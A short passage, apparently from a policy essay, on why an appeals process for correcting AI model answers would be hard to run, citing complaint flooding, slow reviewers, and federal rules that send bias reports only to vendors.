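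Appeals would be harder to run for an assistant than for an encyclopedia, which has one article to correct. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so a company would have to make sure that a correction held across different wordings, languages and user profiles. Organised groups could flood the process with complaints, much as political operatives used the Fairness Doctrine against radio stations they disliked. Reviewers might also be slow, and people often most need an agreed account in the first hours after an event like the Minneapolis shooting.

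No one seems to have published a test of such a system for a major assistant. The federal rules on AI purchases require vendors to provide a way to report biased answers, but these reports go to the vendor, and the public may never learn what the vendor decided or why.
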